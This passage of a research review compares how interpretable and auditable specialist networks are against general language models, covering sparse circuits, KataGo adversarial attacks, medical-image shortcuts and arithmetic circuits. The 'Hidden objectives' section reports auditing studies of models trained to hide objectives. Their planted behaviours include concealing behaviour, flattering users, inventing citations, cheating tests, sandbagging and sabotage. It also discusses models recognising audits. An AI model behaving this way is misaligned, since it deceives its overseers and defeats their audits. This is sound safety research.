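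The evolved networks and those trained by gradient descent were equal in breadth, capability and size, so none of these can explain why the evolved ones were more orderly. A network can be about as narrow as possible and still be disorganised inside. Evolution may have had an unfair advantage, however, because people kept picking networks whose altered copies looked good, which favours networks in which small changes have sensible effects. Kumar and colleagues also do not claim that gradient descent must always produce disorder. *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) argues that orderly solutions are rare among those that solve a problem. *Are UFOs Real?* (2026) proposes an extra term in the training loss that rewards regular activation patterns.

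### Language models with few connections

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) changed the architecture instead. They trained small language models on Python code and forced most of the weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. They compared the sparse models with ordinary, dense ones that predicted code equally well.

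For each of 20 simple tasks, such as closing a string with the right kind of quotation mark, the researchers searched for the smallest circuit that could still do the task. They held everything outside the circuit at its average activation. Circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller. The quotation-mark circuit had 12 nodes and nine connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, another records whether it is single or double, and an attention head copies that record to the end of the string.

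The circuit for nested lists estimates how deeply lists are nested by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text, so a very long list should dilute the signal. As predicted, the full model failed on long nested lists, and so did dense models of similar ability. This suggests that studying a readable model can sometimes reveal a fault in an unreadable one.

The sparse and dense models are both specialists, since they were trained only on Python, but this narrow training did not give the dense models small circuits. Enlarging a model while keeping the number of non-zero weights the same made it both more capable and easier to interpret.

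Small circuits aren't always understandable. The researchers fully worked through only three, chosen because they looked simple, and each took about a day. In harder tasks, concepts were still spread over nodes that also had other functions. Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as dense models of similar ability. The researchers also had trouble scaling them beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights without losing interpretability.

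Other work finds that sparsity helps interpretability. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports explanations for a substantial share of the individual non-zero weights in weight-sparse transformers, but not in dense ones. In *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025), a sparsity penalty made the neurons of image networks more specific and less polysemantic.

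### Dictionaries for large language models

For a large general model, the most detailed figures come from the dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet. Templeton and colleagues trained three, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million entries. In each, fewer than 300 entries were active on an average token, and the dictionary explained at least 65% of the variation in the activations of a single layer.

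The largest dictionary for Claude has 2,048 times as many entries as the one for the protein model ESMC, but researchers choose the number of entries before training, so the ratio is weak evidence about the models. Even for the same Claude model, the number of entries in use ranged from about 1.0 million and 2.7 million in the two smaller dictionaries to roughly 12 million in the largest. The best dictionary size also kept growing with more computing over the range that the team tested, so there was no natural size at which to stop.

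The unexplained remainder is just as hard to compare. Lin's team explained more than 60% of the variation for each part of the chess network BT4, and the figure for Claude is 65%, but the two percentages measure different things. The chess replacements predicted what one part of a layer adds, while the dictionaries for Claude rebuilt the running total. The chess replacements also had only 30 active features per square, and allowing more raises the percentage without any change to the model.

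Even with identical tools, the model whose variation is explained more fully can be harder for people to understand. Colin and colleagues gave SigLIP and ViT-B dictionaries of the same size with the same number of active entries. SigLIP's dictionary explained 90% of the variation in that model and ViT-B's explained 72%, yet people understood ViT-B's entries much better.

### Which variables changed

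*MetaOthello* comes closest to changing breadth alone, but it covers only a few variants of one board game. Colin and colleagues compared more realistic models, but the models' training objectives also differed. In most other studies, capability changed along with size or data. Large differences also appeared when researchers kept the subject the same and changed only how the network learned or how many connections it had.

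| Study | What varied | What else differed | Where the result points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olah's observations | Strength of image classifiers | Data, layout and size | Clearer with strength, after an early dip |
| CoinRun | Number of levels in one game | Skill on new levels | More variety within a domain helps |
| *MetaOthello* | One set of rules or two | Total amount of training data | Slightly favours narrow training |
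| Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) | Size, data and design of nine vision models | Often several of these at once | No gain from scale |
| Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) | Accuracy of 835 vision models | Size, data and design | More accurate models are slightly less clear |
| Colin and colleagues | Training on labelled images or general-purpose training, at similar size | Training objective and amount of data | Favours the narrower models |
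| Bills and colleagues | Size of language models | Capability | Neurons in larger models are harder to explain |
| Dravid and colleagues | Size of language and vision models | Capability | More clear neurons, but a smaller share |
| Kumar and colleagues | Evolution or gradient descent | People's choices during evolution | Training method matters at equal breadth, skill and size |
| Gao and colleagues | Share of weights that are zero, at equal skill | Total size and computing | Sparse connections give smaller circuits |
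| Templeton and colleagues | Size of the dictionary for one model | Length of dictionary training | The feature count depends on the tool |

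## Audit tests and whether hidden faults were found

A direct test of whether specialist models are easier to audit would check if auditors find faults in them that they would miss in a general model. Nobody appears to have run this test, but researchers have found real faults in specialist models, and others have planted faults in language models for auditors to find.

### The case from the development process

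One good argument for specialist models applies even if auditors can't see inside them. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*, a 2026 paper about policing, explains that developers of a narrow system have to define the task in advance, collect examples labelled with the right answers, and train the model to reduce a measurable error. An auditor can reuse all of this. The auditor can use the labels to calculate an error rate and compare it between ethnic groups, and the training data may reveal which groups are missing. When the output is a single score, the auditor can also change one input at a time and see how the score changes, which can expose a model that relies on something irrelevant.

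A general model may have to summarise a witness statement, but an error rate can't be calculated because there is no agreed definition of a correct summary. Computer code can be tested automatically, but the tests can miss problems. The policing paper cites a 2025 study by Rein in which code from general models often passed its tests but was still unfit for use. A police force that uses a commercial model through a vendor's interface also has no access to the model's internals.

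The paper concedes that narrow systems have a poor record in criminal justice, so a careful development process doesn't guarantee a safe product. Its argument also applies best to specialist models that learned from labelled examples. ESM-2 and AlphaZero learned without such labels, so auditors have no existing labels to reuse.

Games make up for this with exact rules and a simulator. In CoinRun, researchers could run 10,000 new levels and count the failures caused by each kind of obstacle, and in chess, known solutions exposed right moves that later layers had overridden. But auditors can't test everything. Suppose a fault appeared in one ordinary game in a million. The chance of seeing it at least once in 10,000 games would be

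$$1-(1-10^{-6})^{10{,}000} \approx 0.01$$

or about 1%. To find such a fault, auditors have to search for it deliberately.

### A hidden weakness in KataGo

KataGo, an open-source Go program released in 2019, plays far better than any human. Many players, including professionals, have used it to analyse games. As far as anyone knows, none had exploited its worst weaknesses before Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a second network, the adversary, to beat it (*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, 2022).

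The adversary played against a fixed copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. It could run KataGo's network on any position to predict KataGo's replies, but it had no access to the weights. It started against early, weak versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones as it improved.

The first adversary got KataGo to pass while the adversary was ahead on points, then passed too, which ended the game. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search, and was trained with only 0.13% of the computing used to train KataGo. KataGo had trained under the particular scoring rules that the trick depended on, so its losses were valid, though a Go player might call the trick a technicality.

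Wang and colleagues then prevented KataGo from passing when this could change the result, and trained a new adversary. It lures KataGo into building a large ring of stones, then captures the whole ring. It won all 1,000 games against the original KataGo playing without search. It also won 97.3% of games when KataGo used 4,096 visits per move (roughly the number of positions its search examines), a setting at which KataGo plays well above human level. At ten million visits, which can take over an hour per move on a powerful home computer, KataGo still lost 72% of games. Training this adversary took about 14% as much computing as training KataGo. The adversary is bad at Go in general, and amateurs beat it easily.

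KataGo's estimates of its chance of winning gave little warning. They were typically above 99% for most of a game and often collapsed only one move before KataGo lost the ring.

Once the researchers had found the weakness, people could understand and use it. One member of the team, a Go expert, studied the adversary's games and then won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot without computer help. The expert also won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start.

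This audit's success depended on exact rules, unlimited test games and a clear definition of failure, which many specialist models have and general models lack. The adversary played against KataGo without using its activations, so the audit didn't require interpretability.

### Why the fixes did not hold

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2025), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested three defences. The first, which KataGo's developer had already added, starts a small share of practice games from positions with rings. For the second, the researchers trained an attacker and a defender in turn for nine rounds. For the third, they replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a transformer they trained from scratch. They then trained new attackers against each defence.

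| Defence | New attack | Defender's visits per move | Games the attacker won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice on ring positions (December 2023 version) | Makes KataGo give away two stones | 512 | 91% |
| Practice on ring positions (May 2024 version) | A larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | A ring around a very small group | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | A long ring with many stones open to capture | 512 | 81% |
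| Transformer | A ring on a crowded board | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences did help. The long-ring attack won only 4% of games once the defender had 4,096 visits. Defending against any one attack was also "quick and easy", according to the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*. In the nine-round defence, training the attackers took 18 times as much computing as training the defenders.

Each fix covered too few cases. In a comment on the forum post *Beyond the board*, KataGo's developer points out that rings differ in size, in how solidly their stones connect, in whether the group inside is safe, and in many other ways, so there are a huge number of combinations. A person would see them all as the same trap, but KataGo seems to learn them piecemeal, much as Othello-GPT relies on many local rules. The repaired program would have passed an audit that only repeated the original attack.

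Tseng and colleagues chose Go partly because a Go program should be easy to make robust. The program plays far better than people on average, an opponent can make only legal moves, and a person can explain to a novice how to avoid the ring attack. Even in this narrow domain, they could not rule out another fault.

### Looking for the cause inside KataGo

Wang and colleagues already knew about KataGo's weakness when they studied its activations. They compared two boards that differed by a single stone, so that only one had a complete ring. The activations were similar in layer 25, but a few channels in layer 26 differed strongly. Training KataGo against the attack changed those channels in much the same way as breaking the ring did. These results suggest where the fault lies, but they don't show what the channels compute.

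KataGo's developer has proposed a mechanism in a comment on *Go has been un-solved*, another forum post. A group's liberties are the empty points next to it, and the group is captured when it has none left. The network might count liberties by passing totals from stone to stone, with each stone adding its own. This gives the right answer along a line of stones, but in a ring a total can come back to the stone where it started, and the network counts the same liberties again. If a ring had three liberties and the total went around twice, the network would count six and evaluate the group as safe.

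A commenter on *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model*, the post about Leela Zero's ladders, suspects that the network instead overcounts eyes, the enclosed spaces that keep a group safe. It would then treat the ring as impossible to capture.

Either error would explain KataGo's misplaced confidence, but nobody appears to have confirmed either from the weights. The transformer's losses are evidence against blaming convolutional layers, which combine neighbouring points, because a transformer can combine distant points directly. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) tests a design that mixes the two, which Tseng and colleagues describe as more robust but still vulnerable. They suspect that self-play is the cause, because a program that trains only against itself may never explore the positions that would expose its mistake.

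Inspection might not have found this fault even with better tools. Tseng and colleagues conclude that Go programs do not represent ring shapes as a feature. If that is right, the fault is a missing concept, which would not appear in any list of the network's features. Probes could have revealed the gap only if somebody had thought to test for rings.

### Shortcuts in medical images

Medical image classifiers are a better example of auditors finding faults by studying what a model responds to. During the COVID-19 pandemic, several groups published networks that seemed to detect the disease from chest X-rays. Researchers at the University of Washington suspected that the networks had learned something else (Allen School, 2021). Because there was so little data on the new disease, the positive images could all come from one collection and the negative ones from another, so a network could score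 well just by recognising the collection.

The team trained networks on data assembled the same way as in the published papers. The networks did well on held-out images from the same source, but their accuracy fell by half on images from elsewhere. The team then tested the networks with saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affect the output, and with artificially altered images. They found that the networks relied partly on text markers, the corners of the image and the patient's position. Networks trained on data from a single region, which seemed less likely to cause the problem, showed a similar drop in accuracy.

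This supports the argument from the development process. The researchers suspected a problem because they knew about the training data, and they confirmed it with labelled images from other hospitals. They then used explanation methods to identify the shortcuts. But the original developers had published their results without noticing the problem, so access to the data helps only if someone inspects it. The drop in accuracy would have exposed a serious fault even if nobody had known its cause.

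DeGrave and several of the same researchers later audited five classifiers that look for skin cancer, including two smartphone apps. DeGrave, Cai and colleagues, in *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*, used a generative network to make two altered versions of each photograph $x$. Both resemble the original, but the classifier puts them on opposite sides of its threshold $\tau$:

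$$f(x_{\text{benign}}) < \tau < f(x_{\text{malignant}})$$

Here $f$ is the classifier's score for cancer. The researchers trained the generator to change only what affects this score, so any visible difference between the two versions should influence it. Two dermatologists independently examined the pairs, blinded and in random order, and described the differences in their own words. The study covered thousands of altered images.

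For all five classifiers, the most common difference was darker pigment in the suspicious spot, which dermatologists also look for. But the classifiers also responded to the surrounding skin, including its texture, hair and any pink tint. Their response to the tint suggested that lighting or camera settings could change a diagnosis. To check this, the researchers shifted the colours of 20,260 images by computer. Pinker images made one classifier less likely to predict cancer and another more likely, in line with what the dermatologists had seen.

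Darker surrounding skin also raised the predicted risk, most noticeably in a classifier trained only on images of light skin. The generator may change skin tone and lighting together, so the researchers couldn't tell which was responsible. Either could make the classifier less reliable for people with dark skin. The dermatologists found this effect without being told to look for it.

Nobody knows how many faults the audit missed, because no known faults had been planted for it to find. The method would tend to miss features that are rare in the images and patterns that a dermatologist can't put into words. It also shows which visible changes affect the output, but not how the network computes it. A related 2024 method called DREAM, whose abstract appears in a Stanford publication list, looks for the signals that networks use to predict a demographic attribute from medical images. The signals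 it identified explained about 15% of the networks' performance in radiology and 42% in dermatology, so even a targeted search left most of the performance unexplained.

Expert vocabulary helped more here than it did with the hidden weakness in Go. Dermatologists could look at two pictures and name the difference, even when no medical textbook treats it as a sign of cancer. An auditor of a protein model can't compare two altered sequences in the same way.

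### Hidden objectives in language models

Researchers test audits of general models with auditing games, in which one team trains a model with a hidden fault and other people try to find it. *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) describes a game in which four teams examined a language model. The model had learned to exploit systematic biases in reward models, which score answers during training, and to conceal this. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the hidden objective, and contrasts this with another game, in which auditors who saw only the models' outputs could not identify the ones that were deliberately underperforming.

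People can't repeat such a game once they know the answer, so researchers have begun to use AI auditors. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that AI agents found the same hidden objective in 13% of attempts, or 42% when researchers pooled findings from several attempts.

*AuditBench* covers a wider range of faults. Sheshadri's team made 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, a general language model, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some models flattered users, and others invented citations or subtly favoured Russia's interests. The team taught each behaviour through example conversations or through invented documents that described it. They then trained each model not to confess, using one of two methods.

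An AI auditor investigated every model 16 times with each set of tools and made up to ten guesses per run. It identified the behaviour in 35.5% of runs using only conversation and in 58.0% with the best tool. With that tool, a helper model wrote many openings for ordinary text, and the model under audit continued them outside the usual chat format.

Tools that read or changed activations were less helpful. On the models that were easiest to audit, they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with stronger training against confession, they did slightly worse than conversation alone. Sparse autoencoders helped little overall, but they did help with a model that was sceptical of AI regulation. The auditor succeeded in one of 16 runs by conversation alone and in eight with a sparse autoencoder, whose features suggested asking about AI policy. With each of two text-only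 tools, it succeeded in 15.

The auditor also failed to use good evidence. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that produced the expected test results without solving them. A sparse autoencoder revealed a feature for the format of competitive programming problems, but the auditor kept asking generic questions about code and puzzles and missed the cheating.

These success rates are generous because a run counted as a success if any of its ten guesses was right, however many false alarms came with it. But they may understate what is possible, since the auditor was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, and better ones now exist. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) did check for false alarms when they tested the audit Anthropic uses before releasing models. A person working with an AI auditor identified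 all three models trained to sabotage the company and flagged neither of two harmless ones. This is encouraging, but the test covered only five models, and the saboteurs were not trained to hide what they were doing.

These figures cannot be compared directly with the results in Go, because the Go adversary could win by exploiting any weakness, while the auditors of language models had to identify a particular behaviour. A fairer comparison would require planting faults in specialist models too, but nobody appears to have run a similar blind test on a chess or protein network.

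### Asking the model

Auditors can question a language model, which they can't do with a chess network. Before they were trained not to reveal their hidden behaviour, the models in *AuditBench* often described it when asked. Some still revealed it after that training. One model gave Anthropic researchers only positive feedback but responded normally to everyone else. When a tool made it write the user's side of a conversation, it wrote messages from users who said they worked at Anthropic. With this clue, the auditor found the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 runs, depending on how the model had learned it.

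But a model's answers can also mislead the auditor. Sheshadri and colleagues tried to make models more honest by adding a direction to their activations. The altered models often admitted to faults they did not have, which sent the auditor after false leads and lowered its success rate from 35.5% to 22.3%. The policing paper also cites evidence that the reasons language models give for their answers often leave out what determined those answers. A classifier that outputs only a score explains less, but it can't give an auditor a false explanation.

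A language model might also recognise an audit and behave differently during it. Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, measured how hard it was to distinguish test conversations from real use. Giving the auditor real instructions, tools and code raised the realism score from 4.6% to 32.8%. The more realistic tests did not significantly change how often models cheated, so this study gave no sign that unrealistic tests had hidden cheating. Audit recognition is less of a concern with a Go program, because it receives a game position rather than a conversation that might reveal the test's purpose.

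### Specialists made from general models

When developers make a domain-specific model by further training a general one, which is known as fine-tuning, the extra training can be easy to detect. Minder and colleagues (2025), whose work Sheshadri's team summarises, compared a model's activations before and after fine-tuning. For the same input $x$, the difference is

$$\delta(x) = h_{\text{tuned}}(x) - h_{\text{base}}(x)$$

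where $h_{\text{base}}$ and $h_{\text{tuned}}$ are the activations at the same layer of the two models. An AI agent that used such differences identified the subject of the fine-tuning significantly more accurately than methods that only prompted the model. For some models trained on invented documents, simple interpretability tools could even recover information about what the documents contained.

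An auditor with access to both versions can therefore quickly find out what a developer added. However, subtracting one version from the other also removes whatever they share. Suppose a hospital fine-tunes a general model to summarise medical records, and the model already had a fault that appears only when someone asks about computer code. Both versions would have the fault, so comparing them might not reveal it. Sheshadri and colleagues had a related problem. They did not remove Llama's existing quirks, so their auditor could have found a real fault that did not count as the right answer.

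Readable traces don't guarantee that auditors will find a planted fault either. In *AuditBench*, the average success rate across tools was 51.3% for models that were trained on documents and trained less heavily against confessing. It was 22.2% for models that were trained on example conversations and more heavily against confessing. Both groups were narrow fine-tunes of the same model, so how a developer adds a behaviour can greatly affect whether auditors find it.

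The policing paper recommends that regulators classify a system by the model inside it, however narrow the product looks. By this rule, the hospital's summariser counts as general, as does any larger system that uses a general model for even one step. The hospital can define the task and test the summaries against real records, but an auditor would also have to consider how the model responds to inputs unrelated to medicine.

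## Whether findings from specialists carry over to large language models

Research on specialist models is more useful if it also helps people understand large language models. A mechanism may carry over. For example, a language model might add numbers the way a small network does. A method for studying specialist models may also work on language models, even if the mechanisms differ. Sometimes the research only gives people confidence that neural networks can be understood at all.

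### Adding numbers

The small networks that learned modular addition placed numbers on circles. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, looked for something similar in three general models with 6 to 8 billion parameters: GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B. They used the 10,000 sums $a+b$ in which both numbers are between 0 and 99, and found that the activations for a number $a$ roughly fit a helix:

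$$h(a) \approx C\,\Big[a,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T},\ \dots\Big]^\top, \qquad T = 2, 5, 10, 100$$

Here $C$ is a fitted matrix, and each period $T$ contributes one circle, as each frequency did in the toy networks. The first term, $a$, stretches the circles into a helix and has no counterpart in the account of the toy networks. The periods also suit the decimal system, unlike the toy network's five frequencies.

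To test the helix, the researchers gave GPT-J a sum with the wrong first number and replaced that number's activations with the helix's version of the activations for the right number. At the best layer, this raised the correct answer's logit by 7.21 on average, compared with 8.34 for the real activations and 3.09 for a polynomial with as many terms. They then traced the steps and found that attention heads copy the two numbers' helices to the last position, layers 14 to 18 build a helix for the sum, and later layers turn it into an answer.

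Kantamneni and Tegmark call this the clock algorithm, but they could not isolate the step in which the model combines the two numbers. In the toy networks, that step distinguishes the clock algorithm from the pizza algorithm, and some researchers now doubt that those networks use the clock algorithm at all. The circles found in the toy networks also appear in large language models, but the evidence that the algorithm does is much weaker.

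Finding circles in a large language model is also not enough to show that a specialist's mechanism carries over. Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Convergent Evolution*, found the same periods of 2, 5 and 10 in every system they examined, including a plain count of how often each number occurs in the training text. They also trained a transformer and an LSTM, an older kind of network, on identical text. The LSTM had the stronger signal at period 10, yet a linear probe could read a number's last digit from it no better than chance. The probe scored 85 on the transformer, on a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect. Kantamneni and Tegmark's result avoids this objection because they tested it with interventions, but a comparison of patterns alone would not.

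### Six months after August

Llama-3.1-8B also stores the months in a circle, but *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) found that it answers "What month is six months after August?" by adding 6 and 8 to get 14, then converting 14 into February. Someone who knew the toy networks might have guessed that it would move six steps around a circle of 12 instead.

The researchers copied the model's layer 18 activations from the months question into its run on an unrelated sum. The model then tended to output 14 and never output a month. Sometimes it output 114 instead, which fits the circles they found in how the model represents numbers. The circles have periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, which all divide 100, so 14 and 114 fall on the same point of every circle. Counting answers like 114, the model gave the predicted sum in over 60% of cases. Copying activations from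 sums into questions about months, weekdays or hours gave the predicted answer at least 40% of the time.

In the layer, 28 neurons, about 0.2% of the total, perform the addition for all four tasks. They form groups that each handle one period. This mechanism is compact even though the model is general, and understanding how it computes sums explains much of how the model handles dates and times.

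The explanation also helped locate a fault. The model often fails when the answer runs past the end of the year. For months questions that it got wrong, such as twenty months after October, the copied activations still produced the right sum (here, 30) in 63% of interventions. In those cases the model made its mistake after the addition, when it converted the sum into a month.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's lightweight model, adds 36 and 59. One path estimates that the sum is near 92. Another finds the last digit with a feature that works like an entry in an addition table: a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. The same feature was active when the model had to work out the year of a journal citation from the volume number. When the researchers replaced it with the feature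 for 9 plus 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998.

*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024) describes the whole process as a "bag of heuristics", in which neurons follow narrow rules, such as one for results between 4 and 6. This is closer to the many local rules in Othello-GPT than to a clock. The accounts may partly overlap, since a circle with period 10 contains the same information as a table of last digits. But both the explanations of toy networks and the disputes about them have carried over to large language models.

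### Boards and spatial relations

Othello-GPT has the design of a language model but was not trained on language. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on Othello, including GPT-2, Llama-2 and Mistral, with and without earlier training on text. After training on almost 24 million artificial games, every model chose an illegal move less than 0.1% of the time. Earlier training on text usually hurt performance when there were few games. After 2,000 artificial games, it raised the error rate of six of the seven models, and GPT-2's rose from 49.2% to 74.4%.

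Yuan and Søgaard then fitted a linear map from one model's activations to another's and measured how well they matched. The average similarity ranged from 69% to 97%, depending on the pair of models and the data. They present this as strong evidence that the models learn the board, but the scores come from the versions not trained on text. The map also compares the models with each other rather than with the true board, so two models could match partly because both encode the number of moves played. The study included no interventions. It suggests that different designs learn Othello in similar ways, but it doesn't show whether a model trained on text represents anything like a board.

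Tehenan, Moya and colleagues (2025) address that question more directly in *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models*. They gave a general model, Llama-3.2 with 3 billion parameters, sentences such as "The cup is above the table." Linear probes could identify the spatial relation almost perfectly, much as they can read the squares in Othello-GPT. The researchers also report evidence from steering that the model uses the directions they found.

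The task is much easier than Othello, though, because the sentence contains the word "above", whereas an Othello network has to work out which discs each move flips. The model's directions also combine less neatly than they first appear to. If they combined neatly, "above" plus "right" would point the same way as "diagonally above and to the right". The similarity between the two was 0.99 after the researchers reduced the activations to a few main directions, but only 0.39 in the full activations.

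### Planning a rhyme

Leela's choice of a first move depended partly on information about the third, and Lindsey and colleagues found a parallel in how Claude 3.5 Haiku writes rhyming verse. Given a line that ended in "grab it", Claude wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active on the line break, before Claude had written any of the second line. Suppressing the "rabbit" features there changed both the rhyming word and the words leading up to it. In a sample of 25 poems, adding a feature for "rabbit" or "green" made the line end in that word 70% of the time. However, the researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they studied.

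Researchers studying Leela knew where to look for the third move because it has its own square on the board. But a word that a language model has not yet written has no position in the text, and later studies disagree about whether models store such a word in advance and, if so, where.

Outsiders cannot reproduce the Claude result because the model is proprietary, as Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) note in *What's the plan?*. They used a simpler method on open models. They averaged the activations at the end of lines with one rhyme, subtracted the average for another rhyme, and added the difference to the activations at a single position. This changed the rhyme, but that alone is weak evidence of planning, because a model could still choose its rhyme at the last moment, using information from the first line that the steering had altered. Maar and colleagues therefore removed the first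 line and the final word of the second, and had the model fill in that word again. It picked a word with the intended rhyme more often than chance, so the rest of the line had been leading up to that rhyme.

Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, used a different test and found little planning of this kind. They steered models towards a new rhyme and compared the resulting lines with the original ones. Under steering, the models completed both sets of lines with the new rhyme about equally often, so the steered lines were no better suited to it. The models' circuits do suggest that attention retrieves the sound of the first line's ending near the end of the second line.

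In *Planning or Improvisation?*, Jacopin (2026) looked for the line-break effect in much smaller models. Steering worked only right next to the rhyme, and it was strong enough to change the text in just two of seven combinations of model, transcoder and rhyme. Jacopin also replaced all the activations on the line break, at every layer, with those from a poem that rhymed differently. This produced the other rhyme in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the replacement. The second test used no transcoder, so missing dictionary features cannot explain the result.

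| Study | Models | Where interventions changed the rhyme | Did earlier words prepare for the new rhyme? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lindsey and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Haiku | The line break | Yes, in the examples shown |
| Maar and colleagues | 23 open models, 1 to 32 billion parameters | The last word of the first line; in Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B, clearly also the line break | Yes |
| Hanna and Ameisen | Qwen-3, 0.6 to 14 billion parameters | The end of the first line, mainly in the two largest models | Hardly |
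| Jacopin | Four open models, 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters | Next to the rhyme | No |

Model size probably explains part of the disagreement. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) compares how well probes predict the rhyme from the line break and from the first word after it. In Gemma-3 models, the line break's advantage grew from 0.11 at 1 billion parameters to 0.38 at 27 billion. If this kind of planning develops only in larger models, researchers who study only small ones could miss it.

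Planning over a shorter distance is easier to confirm. Hanna and Ameisen had Qwen-3 models complete "Someone who handles financial records is", where the right next word is "an" because "accountant" follows. Only the model with 14 billion parameters chose "an" reliably. Removing its features for the planned word made it choose "an" less often. Strengthening the same kind of features fivefold helped the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters in cases they had got wrong, so these smaller models already had part of the mechanism.

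### Which way the methods travelled

Many of the tools that researchers use on specialist models came from work on language models. The logit lens began as a 2020 forum post about GPT, and Sandmann's team adapted it to chess six years later. Researchers developed sparse autoencoders largely on language models before Simon and Zou applied them to protein models. Hanna and Ameisen credit transcoders to a 2024 paper by Dunefsky and colleagues on circuits in language models, and Lin's team has since trained transcoders on the chess network BT4. Yuan and Søgaard's method for comparing Othello models came from work on matching words between languages.

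Image classifiers are the main exception, because the study of circuits began with them and today's circuit tracing in language models builds on that work. Researchers also learned of the clock algorithm from toy arithmetic models and could then look for it elsewhere.

Specialist models have mostly been useful for checking whether interpretability methods work. Tests on Othello-playing networks showed that sparse autoencoders can miss facts known to be in the network, and tests on networks that combine permutations showed that interventions can support a wrong explanation. These failures should worry people who study language models, since a method that misses a known answer can also miss an unknown one. Successes are less informative because researchers can check results against a complete list of the squares on a board, but have no such list of a language model's aims.

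Researchers do not always need a specialist model to study tasks with easily checked answers, because general models perform such tasks too. For example, Kantamneni and Tegmark used 10,000 addition problems, and Hanna and Ameisen checked rhymes with a pronouncing dictionary.

### Do results on small tasks scale?

In *Why I'm Moving from Mechanistic to Prosaic Interpretability*, the researcher Daniel Tan explains why he gave up mechanistic interpretability. He wants to understand a model's goals and beliefs, and thinks that explaining modular addition matters only if the insights extend to such questions. He argues that if mechanistic interpretability worked well, researchers would already have mapped many interesting circuits in open models with 7 billion parameters. When he looked for a circuit behind refusals in a smaller model, he found almost nothing. He now prefers "prosaic" work, which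 draws general conclusions from experiments without relying on a theory of what happens inside networks.

Lindsey and colleagues have published their circuits for Claude since Tan wrote this, which weakens his complaint about the lack of interesting examples. His point about goals and beliefs still holds, because finding how a model picks a rhyme falls far short of identifying its goals.

In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Hendrycks and Hiscott doubt that anyone could reduce the behaviour of an advanced model, whose weights take up terabytes, to something a person can grasp without losing the rare cases that matter most for safety. They compare AI models to the weather, which meteorologists predict without following each molecule. They also cite a 2023 DeepMind study of Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model. Researchers took months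 to find the parts involved in one task, and those parts worked less well when the format of the task changed slightly.

The argument about rare cases is strong, but it applies to specialists too. KataGo's weakness was a rare case, and a chess network is far too large to summarise in a paragraph. If Hendrycks and Hiscott are right, narrow training won't make a network easier to interpret unless the network is also tiny. The Chinchilla result is less representative than they suggest. Llama's addition neurons worked across four kinds of question, and Claude's last-digit feature worked on both sums and citations. An explanation can also be useful without covering the whole model, as when Feucht and colleagues traced errors about months to a particular step.

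Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend starting from patterns across many neurons, such as a direction for honesty, and using them to control behaviour. This approach also has problems. In *AuditBench*, for example, a direction for honesty produced false confessions.

Their most direct evidence concerns sparse autoencoders. In March 2025, researchers at Google DeepMind said they were giving this work lower priority after disappointing results. On one task, detecting harmful intent in users' messages, the autoencoders did worse than a simple baseline. Earlier results in Othello were similar. But both tests used concepts that researchers could name in advance, so neither measured how well the autoencoders find unexpected ones.

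Automation is the main hope for scaling. One commenter on Tan's post thought it plausible that automated methods would improve quickly, but not likely enough to rely on. Tan was not convinced by another researcher's view that stronger AI would make ambitious interpretability possible in time. The GPT-5 descriptions of ESMC's features show that automation can label features in bulk, but Tan asked for explanations of how a model reasons.

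The 2026 studies support some of the earlier results in more models, though few of those models are near the frontier. Fu and colleagues could read a number's remainder after division by 2, 5 or 10 almost perfectly in models with up to 671 billion parameters. This shows that the models represent the remainder, but it doesn't show how they compute or use it. The studies that intervened on rhymes or arithmetic used models with at most 32 billion parameters. Hanna and Ameisen say that circuit research on open models above 8 billion parameters is still rare, partly because few large models have public transcoders.

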